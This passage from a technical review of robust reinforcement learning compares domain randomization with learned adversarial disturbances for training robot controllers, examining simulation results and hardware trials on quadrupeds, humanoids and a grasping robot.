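A more serious concern is that the test adversary mostly held the errors near their limits. Random errors that change from step to step would rarely stay there, so the policies trained with them got little training under lasting errors. A stronger baseline would draw the coefficient errors once per flight and hold them, as domain randomization usually does with masses. Marquis and colleagues also didn't report how the two groups compare under random errors, where randomization might do better. They warn that their results depend on the formulation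 and tuning they used.

*Keep on Going* (2025) also held learned attacks and random disturbances to the same types and sizes, this time on humanoid robots. Random disturbances lowered the success rate of the baseline policies but had no effect on the adversarially trained ones. The learned attacks did more damage. Using the same limits removes one source of bias from the comparison, but training budgets may still differ.

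### Why the rankings differ

In most of these comparisons, the method whose training more closely resembled the test did better. Randomization did well on grids of fixed parameters like those used in its training, while adversarial training did well against adversaries. Randomization had the same advantage on the validation tests in Vinitsky and colleagues' population study. A fair comparison would use both kinds of test, plus a kind of change that neither method's training included.

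What is being disturbed also affects the comparison. Training against pushes to a foot gives the protagonist different practice than training under varied gravity, whether or not the disturbances are learned. Comparing learned forces with random forces removes this difference. In Lee and Lee's double-pendulum tests, the 2017 method beat random forces only under the larger test forces, which fits the idea that an adversary helps mainly with severe disturbances.

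The choice of base algorithm may reverse the ranking of domain randomization and the 2017 adversarial method. On Ant with three varying masses, Tanabe and colleagues reported worst-case returns of −320 for randomization on TD3 and −2,380 for the 2017 method on DDPG. In RRLS, where both methods used TD3, the worst-case returns for the same three masses were 20 for randomization and 960 for the 2017 method. The training procedures may have differed in other ways, so the base algorithm isn't the only possible cause.

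Performance also depends on how a method searches for the worst case. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) replaces the alternating game with a series of ordinary training problems. On Hopper with varying friction and torso mass, this approach's worst-case return was about six times M2TD3's, but on the comparable Ant task it was less than a quarter of M2TD3's.

Randomization also has an important setting, its range. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared narrow and wide ranges. Narrow randomization often improved on training without variation, but widening the range could reduce the gain. Wide ranges didn't reliably do better even in tests outside the narrow range. In a task where a finger spins an object, policies trained with narrow randomization did well on dynamics they had never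 trained on. A wide range covers more robots but makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice for each kind of robot.

A study that tests randomization with only one range may therefore underrate it. RobustRLlib's range for the walking robots was narrow, at 10% either way, while the RRLS ranges were extremely wide. Neither result shows how well randomization could do with a well-chosen range. Similarly, a study that tests an adversary with only one force limit may not show how well it could do with a well-chosen limit.

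Adversarial training probably also needs longer runs. The aircraft policies trained with an adversary went from worst to best between 100 and 500 iterations. In RRLS, the 2017 method learned Walker2d slowly and leveled off only near the end of its 5 million steps, while randomization improved quickly at the start. Stopping early therefore favors randomization. If a comparison matches only the protagonist's updates, adversarial training has the advantage because the adversary's own training isn't counted. Reporting results at several totals of simulated steps would show both effects.

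### Combining the two

EPOpt and Kim and Sreenath's method randomize the parameters but give difficult cases more weight. Tanabe and colleagues also made a softened version of M2TD3 that gives some weight to the average return. On HalfCheetah with three varying parameters, the softened version's worst-case return was 40% higher than randomization's and 65% higher than the original M2TD3's, so training only for the worst case is evidently not always the best way to improve it.

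An adversary can also act during only part of training. In two of their tasks, a maze and car racing, Chen and colleagues let the protagonist of the 2017 method practice alone for the first 40,000 to 300,000 steps. After that, the adversary applied no force a quarter to half of the time. This schedule lets the protagonist learn the task first and keeps ordinary conditions in the training data.

SPiDR uses domain randomization without a learned adversary. It compares the next states predicted under different sampled dynamics and adds a safety penalty where they disagree. In RobustRLlib's drawer task, SPiDR and PPO with domain randomization both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes under unfamiliar physics. SPiDR stayed within the joint strain limit in 84% of episodes, while PPO never did. PPO's training objective had no safety limit, so the difference comes from the whole SPiDR method, not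 just from how it handles uncertain dynamics.

Other methods keep the random draws but learn the distribution they come from. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) compares three:

- OpenAI's automatic domain randomization starts with a small part of the range and expands it, testing the policy at the boundaries.
- DORAEMON makes the distribution as broad as it can while keeping the estimated success rate above a chosen level.
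- GoFlow, the paper's own method, uses a neural network that can represent irregular regions and dependencies between parameters.

GoFlow did particularly well when the conditions the robot could handle were off-center or depended on several parameters together. For example, if the robot can manage a heavy load only with high friction, separate ranges for load and friction will include combinations it can't handle, while a joint distribution can leave them out. But GoFlow's distribution follows the policy's success, as in Mozifian and colleagues' method, so it can also leave out hard cases that a real robot will meet.

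For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics and motor behavior first, then randomizing what remains uncertain. An adversary could search the same reduced range. A narrower range leaves both methods less variation to guard against and gives the adversary fewer chances to find a worst case that no real robot would have.

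## Evidence from physical robots

Nearly all the comparisons so far ran in simulation, where the test robot differs from the training robot only in ways that a researcher has programmed. Hardware tests are better evidence of robustness because a physical robot also differs in ways that nobody thought to program. However, researchers often run these tests only to show that a controller works, which does not show what the adversary contributed.

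### What a hardware trial has to compare

If a walking robot stays on its feet when kicked, and its policy was trained against an adversary, the adversary may be the reason. But the policy was probably also trained with randomized friction and motor strength, a carefully designed reward, and thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Isolating the adversary's effect requires testing a second policy on the same robot, trained identically and for just as long, but with random disturbances of the same kind and size in place of the adversary's. A baseline trained without disturbances, like the one in the 2017 MuJoCo experiments, can't show whether the adversary helped more than random disturbances would have.

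Small differences between policies take many trials to detect. If one policy succeeds in 70% of attempts and another in 80%, an experimenter needs about 290 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For success rates of 50% and 90%, about 20 attempts each are enough. As in simulation, experimenters also need to train several policies with each method. If people deliver the pushes, they shouldn't know which policy is running, because they may unintentionally push harder when testing one policy than the other.

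### A robot that attacks its own grasp

Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, trained the protagonist and its adversaries on a physical robot, a two-armed Baxter. The protagonist learned to pick up objects. One adversary shook the arm holding the object, and another used the robot's other arm to try to snatch it away. Because training used no simulator, the experiment tests whether an adversary improves learning on hardware, but not whether it helps sim-to-real transfer.

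The protagonist's network looks at a small patch of the camera image and estimates the chance that a grasp there will succeed at each of 18 angles. The adversary's network sees the same patch, rotated to match the gripper, and estimates the chance that each of its actions will dislodge the object. It chooses among 15 shakes or 36 snatches. After each grasp, the protagonist's training target is

$$y=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the grasp failed}\\ 1-\alpha\max_u p_{\text{adv}}(u) & \text{if it succeeded}\end{cases}$$

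where $p_{\text{adv}}(u)$ is the adversary's estimated chance of success with action $u$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the adversary counts. With $\alpha=1$, a grasp that the adversary expects to break 80% of the time gets a target of only 0.2. The force sensor in the gripper, which supplied the training signal in earlier work, would have recorded that grasp as a plain success.

Training started from a network that had learned from 40,000 grasps. The shaking stage added 9,000 attempts. About 2,400 of them succeeded, and the adversary then broke about 500 of those grasps. The snatching stage continued from the resulting network with another 2,000 attempts. The baseline learned from 56,000 grasps without an adversary, slightly more than the adversarial networks learned from.

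Pinto and colleagues tested each network on ten unfamiliar objects, with ten tries per object. In the full-force test, they also used rubber fingertips and evaluated ten times as many image patches.

| Test | No adversary | Shaking | Shaking, then snatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gripping force | 68% | 80% | 82% |
| A fifth of full force | 47% | 58% | 65% |

If all 100 tries were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 68% and 82% about 2% of the time. But tries with the same object tend to have similar results, so another set of ten objects could give a noticeably different gain. At full force, the final network did better than the baseline on five objects, equally well on four, and worse on a hand tool, where successes fell from ten to six.

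The experiment had no control with random shakes. A grasp that survives a random shake is also more likely to be firm than one that merely lifts the object, so random shakes might have improved the training targets almost as much as learned attacks did. The weak grip used while collecting the adversarial data may also have helped by exposing poor grasps. The results show that attacking grasps can be more useful than collecting more of them, but not that a robot has to learn which attacks to use.

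### Attacks on controllers trained with randomization

An adversary can also test a controller after training. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Takahiro Miki and colleagues had designed the controller for rough terrain and trained it with randomization. The team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in caves and tunnels, had used it.

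The adversary observed what the controller observed and could interfere through three channels.

| Channel | Largest change | Used on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity commands | 0.5 m/s forward or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning | Yes |
| Estimated orientation | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw | Yes |
| Forces on the feet | 15 N | No |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, which ruled out implausible jumps. An orientation error of 3° is realistic, since motion capture found an error almost that large in the robot's own estimate on a flat indoor floor. Within these limits, disturbing any two channels together could topple the simulated robot, but disturbing only one could not.

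Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for making the robot fall, tilt, shake or exceed its torque limits. When they instead used the negative of the walking reward, as in a zero-sum game, the adversary failed to topple the robot. A fallen robot gets a reward of zero, while one that keeps walking badly can accumulate penalties, so the zero-sum adversary learned to make the robot walk badly rather than fall. An engineer who cares mainly about falls may therefore need a separate reward for the adversary.

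On the physical ANYmal, the researchers altered the commands and the orientation estimate while the robot walked on flat ground. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance, and an emergency stop ended the test before it hit the floor. It stayed up when the errors were limited to 2°. Both results matched the simulator's predictions, so the weakness wasn't an artifact of the simulated physics.

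The researchers then retrained the controller in simulation. Each simulated robot had a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary, which used all three channels, instead of the usual random disturbances. New adversaries couldn't topple a robot running the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The physical robot also withstood these attacks while an operator gave it additional pushes. It coped with a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress under the retrained controller, but quickly lost its balance on both under the original. Retraining had little effect on ordinary walking, changing average speed-tracking errors by less than 0.01 m/s on four kinds of simulated terrain.

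This comparison tests a controller trained only with randomization and its adversarially retrained version on the same robot. But Shi and colleagues give no trial counts for the hardware tests, and the retrained controller had extra training. A third controller, given the same amount of extra training but with only random disturbances, would show how much the adversary added.

The failed attacks at 5° are encouraging but can't rule out other weaknesses. In simulation, Shi and colleagues trained a simpler controller with pushes mostly along the length of the robot's body. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing from the left. Retraining made the robot resist those pushes, but a second adversary toppled it from the right. After another round of retraining, the robot resisted pushes from both sides much better.

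### A learned disturber for four-legged robots

In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the adversary during the main training. Their disturber network observes the robot's state and outputs a three-dimensional force of up to 100 N. The disturber and the robot's control policy both train with PPO. Every simulated robot also gets random values for friction, motor strength, control delay and other parameters.

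The researchers define the cost $C_t$ as the highest possible task reward minus the reward the robot actually gets for following commands. The disturber earns $C_t-\eta I_t$, where $I_t$ is the intensity of its force and $\eta$ sets the price of force. The protagonist maximizes its usual reward while trying to satisfy the constraint

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta I_t-C_t+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]>0,$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected future cost from state $s$. If $\eta=0.004$ per newton, for example, a force of 60 N allows a cost of 0.24. A cost of 0.3 would break the constraint if the expected future cost stayed the same. If the robot is recovering and its expected future cost drops by 0.1, the allowance rises to 0.34. This resembles Zhai and colleagues' dissipation condition, with $V$ in the role of stored energy.

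When a batch of training data breaks the constraint, the algorithm gives the constraint more weight in the next update. It also moves $\eta$ a tenth of the way toward the latest ratio of total cost to total force, so the limit tightens as the policy improves and loosens if it gets worse. Long and colleagues prove that a policy has bounded cost relative to the force if the condition holds in every state it visits in the long run. Training enforces the condition only on average and only against the current disturber, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will withstand every push.

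Their simulated experiment separates the effects of the disturber and the constraint by comparing four policies:

- the full method, with both
- a learned disturber without the constraint
- random forces with the constraint
- random forces without the constraint, which served as the baseline

For the two random-force policies, the maximum force increased steadily from 0 to 100 N during training, because using 100 N from the start made training collapse. The tests were on slopes, stairs and uneven ground, with 32 runs per condition.

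Under continuous random forces, the full method followed speed commands about as well as the baseline on slopes and better on the other terrain. It also recovered more precisely from sudden 150 N pushes, especially on stairs and uneven ground. In the hardest test, Long and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new disturber against it. The three comparison policies failed at the first attack, while the full method withstood many attacks.

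The policy trained with a learned disturber but no constraint failed immediately, even under random forces, so training with the disturber alone was worse here than training with random forces. Comparing the full method with training on random forces plus the constraint isolates the disturber's effect, and the full method did better. But the results described are for only one trained policy of each kind.

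The hardware tests lack this control. Long and colleagues ran their policy on a Unitree Aliengo, which walked over stairs, slopes, platforms and slippery surfaces while people kicked it and pulled on its body and legs. A second robot, a Unitree A1, balanced on its hind legs. The project page for *Learning H-infinity Locomotion Control* shows it being hit by 3 kg and 5 kg balls and pushed by an adult, and describes the real-robot results as qualitative. Neither the paper nor the page gives success rates for these tests.

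Besides the learned policy, the hardware videos show only the robot's built-in model predictive controller, which plans its motion from equations. The two appear side by side on a greased surface. They differ in nearly every respect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training against the disturber.

A controller that survives a few kicks may also have weaknesses that people rarely find but a learned attack finds quickly. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated ANYmal robot running a simple controller trained without random pushes. Each volunteer had five minutes and could use joysticks to push the robot and change its commands. Only three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned adversary with similar limits needed 1.4 seconds.

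### Selective attacks on a humanoid

Counted hardware trials with a randomization-only policy are available for the Unitree G1 humanoid. In *Keep on Going*, the adversary decides at every step whether to attack. If $b_t=1$, it changes what the protagonist observes by $\delta^s_t$ and the resulting motor command by $\delta^a_t$. If $b_t=0$, it does nothing. The robot executes

$$a_t^{\text{exec}}=\pi(s_t+b_t\delta^s_t)+b_t\delta^a_t.$$

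An altered observation resembles a bad sensor reading, which makes the policy respond to a state the robot isn't in. An altered action resembles a worn or delayed motor, so the robot may move wrongly even when the policy chooses the right command.

The adversary receives a reward for causing failures and a penalty $\lambda$ for each attack, so it does best by attacking only when the robot is vulnerable. In one simulated run, it did not attack on flat ground but attacked as the robot prepared to climb stairs. When tested without disturbances, policies trained against an adversary that attacked at every step did worse than policies trained with randomization, a sign of over-conservatism. Training with selective attacks caused a smaller drop in performance. Performance was best at $\lambda=0.1$ and fell when a higher penalty made attacks too rare.

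The simulated comparison mentioned earlier set equal limits for random disturbances and learned attacks. Policies trained with randomization succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances but in none under learned attacks. Adversarially trained policies succeeded in 97.4% of runs under random disturbances and 95.7% under learned attacks.

On the physical robot, each terrain test consisted of five groups of ten trials. The table gives the success rates.

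| Terrain | Randomization | Selective adversary | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% | 36 |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% | 37 |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% | 22 |
| Sand | 73% | 90% | 17 |
| Grass | 82% | 95% | 13 |

The average rises from 65% to 90%, a gain of 25 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms, so the stated improvement of 40% is presumably relative. The adversary altered signals inside the controller during training, whereas these trials varied the ground, so the gains aren't limited to that kind of attack. They are also much larger than the 3-point lead under random disturbances in simulation, although those runs covered different terrain and a second task.

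Fifty trials can only produce even percentages, but half the success rates in the table are odd, so the published description of the trials or the scoring must be incomplete. The differences on slopes and stairs are still far too large to be chance variation between trials.

The adversarial training also started from a policy that had already learned to walk. The comparison is fair only if the randomization policy received as many additional updates. If each row compares one trained policy per method, part of the difference could come from chance differences between training runs.

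The physical robot also had to follow a 120-second dance. With the randomization policy, it lost its balance after 65 seconds. With the adversarially trained policy, it completed the dance with a 32% lower tracking error. The researchers do not report how many times they attempted the dance, so this result is much weaker evidence than the terrain trials.

The hardware results don't show how much of the gain came from training against altered observations and how much from training against altered actions, because the adversary used both together. Better tolerance of bad sensor readings might account for nearly all of the gain, or the two kinds of attack might help only in combination. Separating their effects would require training two more policies, one against altered observations alone and one against altered actions alone, with the same limits and amount of training.

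### Random interference in a manipulation task

Disturbances described as "adversarial" are sometimes random rather than learned. In *HyperSim*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a Galaxea R1 humanoid to move an object from a deep bin to one beside it. In their adversarial trajectories, when the gripper gets close, the simulated object suddenly jumps to a new position and orientation drawn uniformly at random, with a shift of 2 to 20 cm along each horizontal axis. A motion planner then computes how to reach the object again. This can happen up to three times in one trajectory.

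The robot's policy learns by imitating these trajectories, not by reinforcement learning. The jumps are a form of randomization concentrated on a difficult moment. No second network chooses them, and no reward favors jumps that cause failure.

In the interference test, a person abruptly moved the object while the robot was reaching for it. Dong and colleagues tested each policy from the same 20 starting arrangements. All the policies used $\pi_0$, a large pre-trained robot model, and learned from 35 human demonstrations.

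| Simulated training data | Reached the object | Completed the task on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trajectories | 30% | 25% |
| With random jumps | 80% | 60% |
| With random jumps and realistic images | 80% | 60% |

The robot completed the task 12 times instead of 5, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time. The evidence is much stronger that it got better at reaching the object, which it did in 16 trials instead of 6. Realistic images made no difference here, so the random jumps probably account for the improvement. The test was close to the training conditions, since in both the object moved just as the robot was about to grasp it.

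Random interference alone more than doubled the success rate, so a study of learned attacks needs a control with random attacks.

### Which results isolate the adversary

The table lists what each comparison on a physical robot can establish.

| Study | Trials on the robot | Compared with | What the difference can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues, grasping | 100 per network and grip setting | More grasps, no attacks | Attacks improve the training data |
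| Shi and colleagues | No counts | The same controller before retraining | Retraining fixed known weaknesses |
| Long and colleagues | No counts | Built-in controller, on grease only | The complete system works |
| *Keep on Going* | 50 per terrain | Randomization | Learned attacks beat random disturbances, if training was otherwise equal |
| Dong and colleagues, HyperSim | 20 per policy | Trajectories without jumps | Random interference helps |

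Of the hardware experiments, the humanoid trials come closest to isolating the effect of a learned adversary. Long and colleagues isolated it more carefully, but only in simulation. Shi and colleagues showed that a learned adversary can find real failures in a controller that has trained with randomization. Learned adversaries are therefore useful for testing even if random disturbances turn out to be just as good for training.

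The earlier tests on physical arms by Mehta and colleagues and by Valassakis and colleagues did not use a zero-sum adversary. The quadrotor and fixed-wing comparisons took place in simulation.

The selective adversary chooses both when to attack and in which direction, and either choice could be responsible for the gain. A comparison with ordinary randomization can't show which. A useful control would apply random changes at the moments the adversary selects. If a policy trained this way did as well on the stairs, a designer could keep the learned timing and drop the learned directions. HyperSim's jumps already use a simple version of this idea, with timing set by a fixed rule and the changes drawn at random.
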